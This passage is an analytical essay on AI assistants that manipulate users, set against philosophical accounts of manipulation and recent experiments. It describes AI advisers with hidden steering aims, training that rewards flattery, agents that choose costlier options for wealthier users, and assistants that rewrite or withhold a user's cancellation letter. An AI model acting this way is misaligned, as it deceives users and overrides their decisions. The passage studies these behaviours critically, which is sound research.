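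Klenk's own account focuses on why manipulators choose their method of influence. They don't choose it to reveal reasons to the other person. The father uses guilt because it works on his daughter, not because it helps her see why she should stay. If he had mentioned his illness because it was a good reason for her to stay, he wouldn't have manipulated her, even if she felt just as guilty. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the old word made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan very carefully.

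This account covers Iago, the husband and the father more easily than any of the others, but it also covers too much. Klenk accepts that a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will take it is manipulating them. He says the same of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. The politician's case is harder to accept, since the voters heard good arguments and were right to find them convincing. The account also covers the candidate in the suit and a host who dims the lights to help her guests relax, because neither is trying to reveal reasons to anyone. We could call all of this manipulation and add that some manipulation is harmless, but we would still have to explain what makes the rest wrong.

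Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no exact definition. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to identify the particular feature people are complaining about and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. Accounts of manipulation still help with this, because each describes a feature we can look for.

### The four phone plans

Suppose for now that the assistant has aims, as a human adviser would. The accounts then classify the four cases as follows:

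| What makes it manipulation | Open advice | Silent ordering | Hidden sponsor | Empty choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection | No | Unclear | Probably | No, because nothing sways her answer |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes, if it misleads her about B or about its motive | Yes, about whether her answer counts |
| Pressure | No | No | Only if it presses her | No |
| Hidden exploitation of a weakness | No | Probably not, because she could ask | Yes, if trusting the assistant is a weakness | Hidden, but it doesn't influence her decision |
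| Indifference to revealing reasons | No, if it gives the reasons because they are good ones | Depends on why B is first | Yes | Yes |

Hidden sponsor comes closest to being manipulation on every account. This helps explain why it can seem worse than empty choice even though it leaves the user more control. She could have insisted on plan C, but the assistant interfered with how she decided whether to do so.

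Empty choice is harder to classify because manipulation usually influences what someone decides. Here the assistant doesn't influence the user's answer, but deceives her about what it will do. Joel Rudinow described a similar combination in 1978. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist sees through him but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man deceives the officer and leaves the psychiatrist no alternative. In empty choice, the assistant does both to the same person. The user wrongly believes her answer will decide what happens, and she would get plan B even if she knew it wouldn't.

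For silent ordering, a lot depends on why the assistant puts B at the top. It may do so to show her which plan it thinks is best, as Levy would suggest, in which case the order gives her a reason and Klenk needn't object. Or it may do so because people tend to take whatever comes first. She would see the same list either way, but we could tell the difference by asking what the assistant would do if people began to favour the last item. If it meant the order as a recommendation, it would keep B at the top. If it was relying on that tendency, it would move B to the bottom.

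### Manipulation without intention

It isn't clear that an assistant has the kind of aims these accounts describe. Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her too little attention. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Still, Joan has motives, even if she doesn't know what they are.

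The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case in which there may be no motive. A program tests different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever lead to the most purchases. It could easily end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some people would say that this isn't manipulation, because the program doesn't intend it. Others would say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that the program manipulates people in a looser sense. Another option is to blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it.

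Companies often train assistants by having people compare replies, then making the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. A company can also train a model to increase engagement, such as how long people keep talking to it or how often they return. If people slightly prefer replies that praise their judgement, training will make praise more common, even if nobody at the company decided to flatter users and the model has no wish to.

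Selection takes the place of intention here. The model praises people because of how praise affected earlier raters, so the praise isn't accidental. If training favoured a phrase because customers who read it bought plan B, that effect explains why the model uses the phrase. A misprinted price could also lead the user to choose B, but its effect on her wouldn't explain the misprint. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also focuses on influence that isn't accidental but needn't be intentional.

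Training for approval can reward a model for giving good reasons, because people like clear explanations and correct answers as well as flattery. But when people can't tell good reasons from bad ones at the time they give the rating, it rewards both equally, which is very close to the indifference that Klenk describes. For example, a sound argument for plan B and a merely persuasive one may look the same until the first bill arrives. Training for engagement can be worse. If a company measures only the length of conversations, an assistant that finds the right plan in two minutes will score lower than one that keeps the user chatting for an hour.

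Whether this counts as manipulation depends on which account we use. Noggle's 1996 account requires a manipulator with its own view of what people ought to believe or feel. A system without such a view couldn't trick anyone in this sense, however many false beliefs it caused. Sunstein's definition concerns the influence itself, so it can apply to a system without intentions. Such a system could also pressure people, at least if it can make refusal unpleasant without meaning to.

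If selection is enough for manipulation, an orchid that evolved to look like a bee is manipulating the bees that visit it, and biologists do sometimes talk this way. But we can't hold anyone responsible for the orchid, whereas a company chooses what to reward in training and can study the results. If the company finds that its measure rewards flattery and keeps using it, the company is indifferent in the ordinary sense, whatever we say about the model. It could even produce the hidden sponsor case without asking for it. If the company rewarded an assistant for earning commission, and only plan B paid commission, the assistant might learn to talk people into B without mentioning the payment.

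A company can also cause this sort of harm while trying to help. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, warn that a system designed to comfort people may make them more dependent on it. In the cases they have in mind, each reply is warm and appropriate, and the harm comes from the pattern over many conversations. Someone checking the replies one at a time for manipulation might not find any.

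## Hidden steering by AI, and whether disclosure cures it

In several recent experiments, researchers gave an AI adviser a secret aim, and most people didn't report noticing it. Users may therefore miss a pattern of manipulation, even though they read every reply and might seem better placed than an inspector to notice it. Researchers have also tried the obvious remedy, telling people about the aim, with mixed results.

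### What users notice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 233 people talk through imaginary decisions with an AI adviser. Some decisions were about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were about emotional problems, such as handling a fight with a close friend (examples from Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. One group got an honest adviser, a second got an adviser with hidden instructions to lead them to a particular worse option, and a third got an adviser with the same instructions plus a list of known manipulation tactics.

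In the shopping decisions, people switched to a worse option in 61% of cases after talking to the adviser with the hidden aim, compared with 28% after talking to the honest one. (Those figures come from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the manipulation tactics barely changed how often people switched.

Most participants still thought the adviser had helped them. In the shopping decisions, 87% called the adviser with the hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the honest one, and in the emotional decisions the two ratings were nearly identical. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have trouble telling these advisers apart. But 13% of those who discussed shopping with the adviser with the hidden aim mentioned, unprompted, signs of an ulterior motive. That rose to 29% when the adviser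 also had the list of tactics, and nobody said this about the honest one. These percentages are minimums, since others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The decisions were also imaginary, so people had little reason to be on their guard.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from hidden steering. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for anonymised cases from their own field, the intensive care of brain injuries and diseases. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to guide them to correct decisions and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% under the first set and 49% under the second. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the steering assistant, 141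 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

In both of these experiments, the AI steered people towards something bad, so a careful person could in principle have caught the error. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested steering where there was no error to catch. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible ways to proceed, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, but more than half of them later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments,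 sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

These specialists weren't obviously mistaken. They had heard a good argument and accepted it, which is how people form most of their opinions. But a reader of the report would also want to know that a different coin flip would probably have led them to argue for the other method with equal conviction, and their explanations left that out.

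### Why eight weeks of hidden persuasion did so little

A much longer experiment suggests that hidden steering is harder than the results so far imply. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for about four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

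Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a statistically significant effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

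The two groups heard very different amounts of persuasion, so this doesn't show that persuasion works better in the open. The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw basic income mentioned. When the assistant brought it up, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Quantity seems to matter a lot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but that coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

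People who encountered the hidden arguments weren't moved much either. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on them was about twice the average for the whole group, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they changed their minds no more. Passing remarks in a conversation about something else apparently don't persuade people much, even when repeated.

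In an earlier test on the same platform, closer to Sabour and colleagues' experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For some of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. This one task shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks of remarks about basic income, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but it suggests that hidden steering works much better when people have come to discuss the topic on which the assistant is steering them.

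A user who asks for help with her phone plan gives the assistant such an opening, so Hidden sponsor resembles Sabour and colleagues' experiment more than it resembles the eight weeks of remarks about basic income. The planted wish, in which months of small jokes make the user thrifty, is closer to those remarks, and Velez and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would work. But the researchers deliberately kept their assistant restrained, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information. An assistant that joked about data every day for a year might have more influence.

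Velez and colleagues also argue that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost. People whose assistant had the hidden instructions were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company pushed harder, more users would notice and leave. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so obviously that it made the news. The risk of losing users seems a fairly good protection against an assistant that keeps bringing up politics, but it is weaker against one that favours a sponsor when someone asks what to buy, because that person expects a recommendation.

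### What an assistant could disclose

Telling people about steering can mean several things. In hidden sponsor, the assistant could disclose:

- *that it steers:* "I may favour some plans over others."
- *towards what:* "I'm trying to get you to take plan B."
- *for whom:* "B's provider pays for each customer I send."
- *by what means:* "I'll describe B warmly and dwell on the drawbacks of the others."

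In the hidden sponsor case, the user can already see that the assistant favours B, so she would learn most from the last two. In the empty choice case, the assistant could tell the user, "I'll sign you up for B whatever you say." That would end the deception, but she would still have no say in which plan she gets.

An assistant can also disclose either a general policy of steering users or a particular instance of it. Bovens drew this distinction in his article on nudges, and he thought a general announcement wasn't enough. If a government announced that it would use subliminal messages on television, viewers would be no better able to spot one. But announcing every nudge as it happens might spoil many of them. Bovens's compromise is that a watchful person should be able to identify each nudge and its purpose. A cafeteria that puts fruit at the front passes this test, since anyone who looks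 can see where the fruit is and work out why.

The test is harder to apply to a personal assistant. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the same counter, so one watchful customer can complain on behalf of the rest. The phone user sees a list the assistant arranged for her alone, and she has nothing to compare it with. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. For an assistant that remembers its users, auditors would also have to invent users with different histories.

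Thaler and Sunstein rely instead on the *publicity principle*, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In their version, a government shouldn't adopt any policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend in public, and they recommend the same rule for companies. This doesn't require anyone to announce each nudge. Listing the plan that suits the user best first is easy to defend in public, so it passes even if the assistant never mentions it. Asking users what they want and then ignoring their answer would be much harder to defend.

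The publicity principle restrains the company more than it informs the user. A company could defend its commissions in an annual report, perhaps on the grounds that they keep the assistant free, but a user who hadn't read the report still wouldn't know about them. Thaler and Sunstein don't treat publicity as sufficient either. They think subliminal messages would be objectionable even if a government announced them in advance, because nobody could monitor them. This is close to Bovens's requirement about watchful people, and a defensible policy seems to need to meet both that requirement and the publicity principle.

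All of these standards assume that somebody knows about the steering. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents identical requests concerning flights, health insurance and graduate programmes, and varied only the personal information attached. Nobody told the agents to consider wealth, but eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when the user asked for the cheapest option. Hiding financial details from the agents largely removed the difference. Hiding other details didn't, and for insurance it could make the difference up to 40% larger, so a user who tried to protect her privacy could end up worse off.

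A company can't disclose an aim it never set and hasn't discovered. It could run tests like Mireshghallah's and publish results such as "This assistant tends to pick more expensive insurance for people who seem rich." This would be useful, but a particular user still wouldn't know whether the assistant had done this to her, and the company would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### Nudges that work in the open

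If nudges depended on ignorance, disclosing them would make them stop working. Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults, and it generally hasn't happened.

In a 2015 study, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Some answers were already selected. The researchers told some people about these defaults before they began, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 for a default contribution to climate protection. They told some people that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both, but none of these disclosures significantly weakened its effect. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent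 by choice*, found that people went along with digital defaults more often when the designer of the choice volunteered information about them.

That last result makes more sense if Levy is right that people treat a default as advice than if defaults work only when people don't notice them. The review *Nudgeability* supports this with experiments in which students chose courses in an imaginary scenario, with some courses already selected. The default had more effect when students learned that the university administration had made the selection. People may trust an adviser more when it is open about its role, and that trust may be justified.

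Advice can't be the whole explanation, however, because some people keep a default out of inertia, whether or not they know why it was chosen. The experiments show that defaults still influence people after disclosure, but most don't show how many people kept the default because they took it as advice and how many because they didn't care enough to switch.

People like defaults less than their behaviour suggests. *And How Would That Make You Feel?* reports three studies that described nudges to people and asked how they would expect to feel. They expected to have less autonomy and be less satisfied with their choice under a default than with open persuasion or no influence. They did not expect these effects from nudges that tell people what others do. These were predictions about imaginary situations, though, and people who encounter a default may feel differently.

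*The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* separates two complaints about nudges. One is that people don't know they are being influenced, which an explanation might fix. The other, which Bovens also makes, is that the influence depends on something people themselves consider irrelevant, such as which item is closest to hand. An explanation doesn't fix this, because knowing about the influence doesn't make that factor relevant.

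Defaults are also unusually easy to disclose. A single sentence can describe the whole influence, and the user can usually undo it with one click. Influence is harder to disclose when an assistant talks someone into a phone plan, because it is spread over dozens of sentences, most of which may be true.

### Labels and warnings on AI persuasion

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure in their e-book experiment. In that experiment, 26.8% of people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot merely listed those books first, and 61.2% did when it tried to persuade them. We can use these figures to calculate the minimum number of choices the persuasion could have changed.

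Salvi and colleagues assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so the groups should be alike apart from the persuasion. Let *A* be the share of people who would pick a sponsored book with either chatbot. Let *M* be the share who would do so only if the chatbot tried to persuade them, and *D* the share who would do so only if it didn't, perhaps because a hard sell puts them off. Then:

A + M = 61.2%

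A + D = 26.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *M* − *D* = 34.4%. Since *D* can't be negative, the persuasion must have moved at least 34 people in every 100 to a sponsored book, with a margin of error of about six either way. If the hard sell put anyone off, *M* must be higher than 34.4%. The figure also leaves out people whom the chatbot talked out of one sponsored book and into another. The same reasoning applies to Herdağdelen and colleagues' specialists, who followed the agent 86% of the time and went against it 14% of the time, so the coin flip determined which method they used in at least 72 of every 100 decisions.

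In a follow-up a few weeks later, Salvi and colleagues warned new participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored." 55.5% of people still picked a sponsored book, down from 61.2%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the warning and labels might have prevented as many as 12 of the 34 changed choices, or none.

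The warning and labels disclosed that the chatbots were steering people and towards which books, but not how. When Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations, the best predictors of a sponsored choice were the caveats the chatbots attached to the *other* books and the short, lifeless descriptions they gave them. People can't tell from a label on the sponsored book that the other books have been described unfairly. The chatbots also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which made the disclosure another selling point.

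Salvi and colleagues also told some of the chatbots to hide what they were doing. Only 15% of people then reported any bias, but the share who picked a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. The persuasion therefore swayed at least 14 people in every 100, instead of 34. Velez and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this drop. Even so, steering 14 customers in every 100 without most of them noticing could be very profitable.

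Warnings did no better in an experiment on writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI assistant that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, and most of them didn't realise that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Telling them about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. The suggestions had less influence when people read them as ordinary text, so part of the effect seems to come from putting the biased view into one's own writing. Warnings may help so little because the assistant's opinion is already mixed in with a person's own sentences by the time she looks for it.

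However, a short warning worked quite well in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each person discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some first read that such programs can have motives besides accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in their opinions by about half. In one experiment, some people were also told which way the chatbot would argue. This made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

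These results don't necessarily conflict. People usually have some views about politics already, and a warning may prompt them to use what they know. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found signs of this when they told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. People who saw the strongest version of this message wrote longer replies and argued back more, and the chatbot persuaded them 28% less than it did people who saw no message. Someone choosing between phone plans or unfamiliar books has much less knowledge to argue from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

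The label also has to disclose the right information. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which telling more than 1,500 Americans that AI had written a message about a policy didn't make the message less persuasive. That isn't surprising, because people who know that AI wrote a message still don't know what it was meant to achieve or what it left out.

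### If disclosed steering still works

Suppose the assistant in the hidden sponsor case tells every user that plan B's provider pays it, and just as many of them take plan B as when the payment was hidden. They may have considered the payment and decided that B was a good plan anyway, in which case the steering was acceptable, at least for people who knew about it. Or they may have known about the payment but been unable to correct for its influence, in which case disclosure hasn't restored their control. The number of people who take B is the same either way, so we need other evidence to tell which is true.

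One approach is to check whether disclosure helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Imagine 200 users. Plan B is best for half of them and plan C for the other half. Without disclosure, the assistant talks 60 people in each half into B. Disclosure could then have any of these effects (the numbers are invented):

| How people respond to the disclosure | Take B when B is best | Take B when C is best | Total who take B |
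|---|---|---|---|
| They check the recommendation | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| They carry on as before | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| They distrust everything | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

Only the people who check have gained control, because their choices now depend more on their needs. But general distrust would look like the best result in a study that measured only how much disclosure reduced sales of B. Users who become generally distrustful avoid some bad advice but also lose some good advice, and they are no better than before at telling them apart.

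Most of the experiments on warnings measured only the total effect on persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result looks at least partly like general distrust, because their chatbot was instructed to be truthful and was correcting economic misconceptions. The people it failed to persuade were more likely to go on believing something that most economists reject. Orchinik and Rand's warning might have worked in the same way, since it helped about as much without naming the direction. But they chose contested political topics, which often have no right answer to compare opinions with. They say future work should try to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

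The readers in Salvi and colleagues' study seem more like people who carried on as before. Books were sponsored at random, so readers who fully discounted the sales talk should have picked sponsored books about as often as people whose chatbot didn't try to persuade them. The warned readers picked them twice as often. However, they were only choosing a book, and probably a decent one, so someone might see the label, recognise the sales talk, and still think the book sounded fun. Many people also kept their books after learning about the experiment, which fits this explanation, though whether later approval can justify steering is a separate question.

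Researchers could also test whether people can set the influence aside when they try. They could offer readers a bonus for choosing the book they would have chosen from neutral descriptions, and compare their choices with those of people who saw only neutral descriptions. If the two groups chose alike, the readers who took sponsored books without a bonus were probably content to be persuaded. If the readers with a bonus still chose sponsored books more often, they would have known about the influence from the label but been unable to remove it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' result points towards this second possibility for writing assistants, since people who knew about the bias presumably didn't want to adopt it.

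The user in the hidden sponsor case would find it hard to correct for the payment even after learning of it. She would know that the assistant has a reason to exaggerate, but not by how much, or which of plan C's drawbacks it has overstated. She would need an independent source, such as a table of what each plan would have cost her last year, and knowing about the payment would give her a reason to look at it.

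Where disclosure doesn't restore control, the remaining option is to change what the assistant does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as weaken it, and that people trusted AI more after it had promoted a theory than after it had debunked one. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This might not work as well for phone plans, because a conspiracy theory usually needs false claims to support it, whereas an assistant can sell plan B by giving only B's true strengths and C's true weaknesses.

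## The right to refuse and the final say

Someone could object that none of this matters much as long as the user can say no. The assistant could show her plan B and wait for her approval before signing her up. If she can decline the plan, edit the order or pick a different plan, she has the final say, however the assistant tried to persuade her. Defenders of nudging can say the same about the cafeteria, where anyone who wants cake can walk past the apples.

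### When an influence is easy to resist

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence preserves a person's freedom of choice only if it leaves every option open and she can easily resist it. To resist it easily, she must be able to notice, without much effort, that something is pushing her towards an option, and to stop herself just as easily from going along with it. An influence fails this test if it weakens these abilities or reaches her when they are already weak, for example because she is tired, anxious, rushed, distracted or deferring to an authority.

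An influence can be both very effective and easy to resist, because the test is what would happen if a user didn't want the option. A list with B at the top might lead nine users in ten to take B, while anyone who preferred C could easily take it. A weak influence can also fail the test. The review *Nudgeability* reports that nudges have fairly modest effects on average, but that average could include a few people who found the nudge very hard to resist.

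*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* distinguishes between resisting "easily" in the sense of needing little willpower and in the sense of needing no special skill. A misleading statistic about phone bills takes no willpower to reject, but most people wouldn't know that they should reject it. For public policy, Saghai asks what the average person could resist. That standard makes sense for a poster that everybody sees, but not for an assistant that has learned when a particular user gives in. The assistant could choose an approach that most people would resist but that user wouldn't.

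Saghai counts deception as hard to resist, because people don't guard against someone they expect to be truthful. Gerald Dworkin objected that a lie doesn't weaken anyone's abilities. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai (2013) accepts this but replies that a lie can stop people from using those abilities. The user in the hidden sponsor case can still turn down a sales pitch, but she thinks she is getting advice.

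Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, agrees that people should be able to notice an influence, but doubts that the ability to hold back is the right condition to add. Bovens imagines a campaign that leaves parents who used to hit their children in a rage unable to do so even if they want to. Saghai's test seems to count this campaign as controlling, yet it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Bovens suspects that what matters is how our inclinations change. In a cafeteria, people come to like healthy food partly through their own choices, but they would have no part in a change produced by subliminal images, even if a government website listed every image.

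I think Saghai can answer the example of the parents. They could presumably have ignored the campaign while it was running, and that is when the test should apply. But this answer creates a difficulty with planted wish, where an assistant could pass the test with every remark and still change what the user wants. She could have ignored any one of the jokes about people who pay for data they never use. After months of them she no longer wants to refuse plan B, so being able to refuse it doesn't help her.

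### Formal and usable exits

A person has a *formal exit* if the rules allow her to refuse. The exit is *usable* if, without much effort, she can find it, understand what she would be refusing, and get what she wants by refusing. A phone contract that customers can cancel only by post has a formal exit that few of them will use.

A user may not know what an AI assistant does when she refuses something. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. In one companion, declining a game makes the program wait longer before the next invitation. One assistant has only a written instruction asking the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so her refusal lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction. In another assistant, a model first decides whether her reply was a refusal, and it could misread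 "maybe later". A second companion adds her reaction to its record of their relationship, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows her this record. They read the programs without running them, so we don't know how often a refusal fails in practice. But users would have trouble telling from the conversation alone which of these systems they were using.

A user can also have a way to refuse and not know that she needs it. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent*, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and, with an AI assistant, wrote a letter urging others to invest. After another investor pulled out, every participant chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. The whole letter appeared in the chat, and they could send it, ask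 for changes or hold it back.

Of those 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter and only seven sent a cancellation. When the assistant did as it was told, 53 of 60 sent a cancellation. People who asked for the letter to announce their exit got a correct one, but those who asked for a change of tone or wording got a tighter letter that still suspended the investment. They could therefore get the right letter only if they had already noticed the problem. On average, the 60 people rated their assistant as no more intent on changing their minds than the obedient one.

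Of the 45 who sent the altered letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. They may have noticed the change and liked it, or come to prefer it after sending the letter. Many people were already wavering, since 26 of the 60 with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring a suspension. The other 11 still wanted to cancel, and they are the clearest failures. They might have read more carefully if real money had been at stake, although people often approve real emails after a glance.

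The assistant in this experiment followed a script, but real models can do the same thing. In a separate test, six models each helped a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 replies provided the email as asked. Another 36 contained an email that presented the decision as a pause or a delay, and 45 withheld the email. The test was designed to provoke this conflict, and newer models may handle it better.

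Scripted assistants that objected openly made people less likely to send a letter, but didn't cause anyone to send the wrong one. Between 47% and 60% of people with these assistants sent a letter, all of them cancellations, compared with 88% when the assistant obeyed.

### Approving a text that misrepresents you

The largest study of the final say is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 2,939 people across three experiments. In the main one, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph about each. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then to say which version they preferred.

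People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better. But when about 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, the AI versions made the same writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also made the writers seem better educated and richer. Röttger and colleagues left out the paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, so these distortions remained even when the writers had the final say.

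Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, but it did, perhaps because they hadn't realised it could. To test this, Röttger and colleagues gave 669 new writers the same task and required some of them to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing. Some warnings mentioned effects people had objected to, such as making their opinion seem more extreme. The warnings didn't reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

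Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't the explanation. People may instead accept some distortion in return for clearer writing, in which case they may have had all the control they wanted. But someone can know that AI tends to exaggerate without being able to find the exaggeration in her own paragraph. A shift of 4.5 points emerges from thousands of readers' ratings, which a writer looking at three or four sentences doesn't have. Editing gives her much less control over how strangers will read the paragraph than over what it says.

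Changing the model was more effective than warning the writers. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration, but training a second model to choose less distorting drafts did. People were less willing to accept the drafts it chose, however, so a company that judged its assistant by how often people approved its drafts would have a reason to leave the distortion in.

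### How often to ask

People don't always feel most in control when an assistant asks them about everything. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had given the researchers some real personal information that they didn't want the others in the chat to know. One version of the agent asked for approval before every message, one never asked, and one asked only when a separate program detected something sensitive.

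People felt more in control with the agent that asked only about risky messages than with the one that always asked. They may also have been better at spotting leaks, as 68% correctly identified whether the agent had revealed private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. With about 150 people in each group, a six-point gap could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests cause decision fatigue, which is plausible, but they didn't measure fatigue. The selective agent relied on a program to decide when to ask, and that program missed about one in six of the disclosures.

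In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) studied who should decide when help arrives. In their study, 66 people slid toy cars around a grid to free a trapped one, with a small cash budget that shrank every second and with every AI move. A third could press a button for help, and a third had no help. The others set a timer before each puzzle, choosing how long they would have to be idle before the AI took over and how many moves it would make. People with the timer did about as well as people with the button, and they rated the AI as more helpful when the researchers adjusted for how much help they had used or how far they had got.

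Luo and colleagues add that people with the timer didn't report a loss of agency, though they had less direct control over when help came. This finding rests largely on written comments from 22 people, so it is weak evidence that they lost no agency. We should also expect it from good delegation, since they had set the timer themselves and could stop the AI while it was moving. The result doesn't support letting an assistant decide for itself when to take over.

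Eight of the 44 people who had the AI's help complained that some of its moves looked random or pointless, although the program always followed a shortest solution. They could stop the AI at any time, but they couldn't tell when they should. Someone who approves a tax form or a phone contract may be in the same position.

If an assistant asks about everything, its user will approve requests without paying attention, but if it asks about little, it makes most of the choices itself. In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 small decisions in a week, and its user would reject five of them if she looked properly. If it asks about all 100, she may skim the requests and catch one bad decision. If it asks about ten that include four of the bad ones, she might read them carefully and catch three. But ten requests picked at random would include, on average, only one bad decision every two weeks.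 Asking less therefore helps only if the assistant is good at predicting what she would reject.

Whoever decides what the assistant asks about also gains power over the user. In the hidden sponsor case, the assistant could get her approval for the price, the start date and the delivery address without ever asking whether it may leave out plans that don't pay commission. The user could set some of the limits herself. One woman Feng and colleagues interviewed let her AI companion act freely but made it ask before paying for takeaway food. Another restricted hers to reading files after it had altered some on her computer. But to set limits like these, a user has to foresee a problem or have already suffered one.

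Even a polite question has a drawback. In the investment experiment, the assistant asked some people whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead. Only 61% of them sent a letter, compared with 88% of those it didn't ask. Some of the people who were asked and didn't send one may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, but an assistant that asked before every email would be tiring.

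### How to tell whether approval does anything

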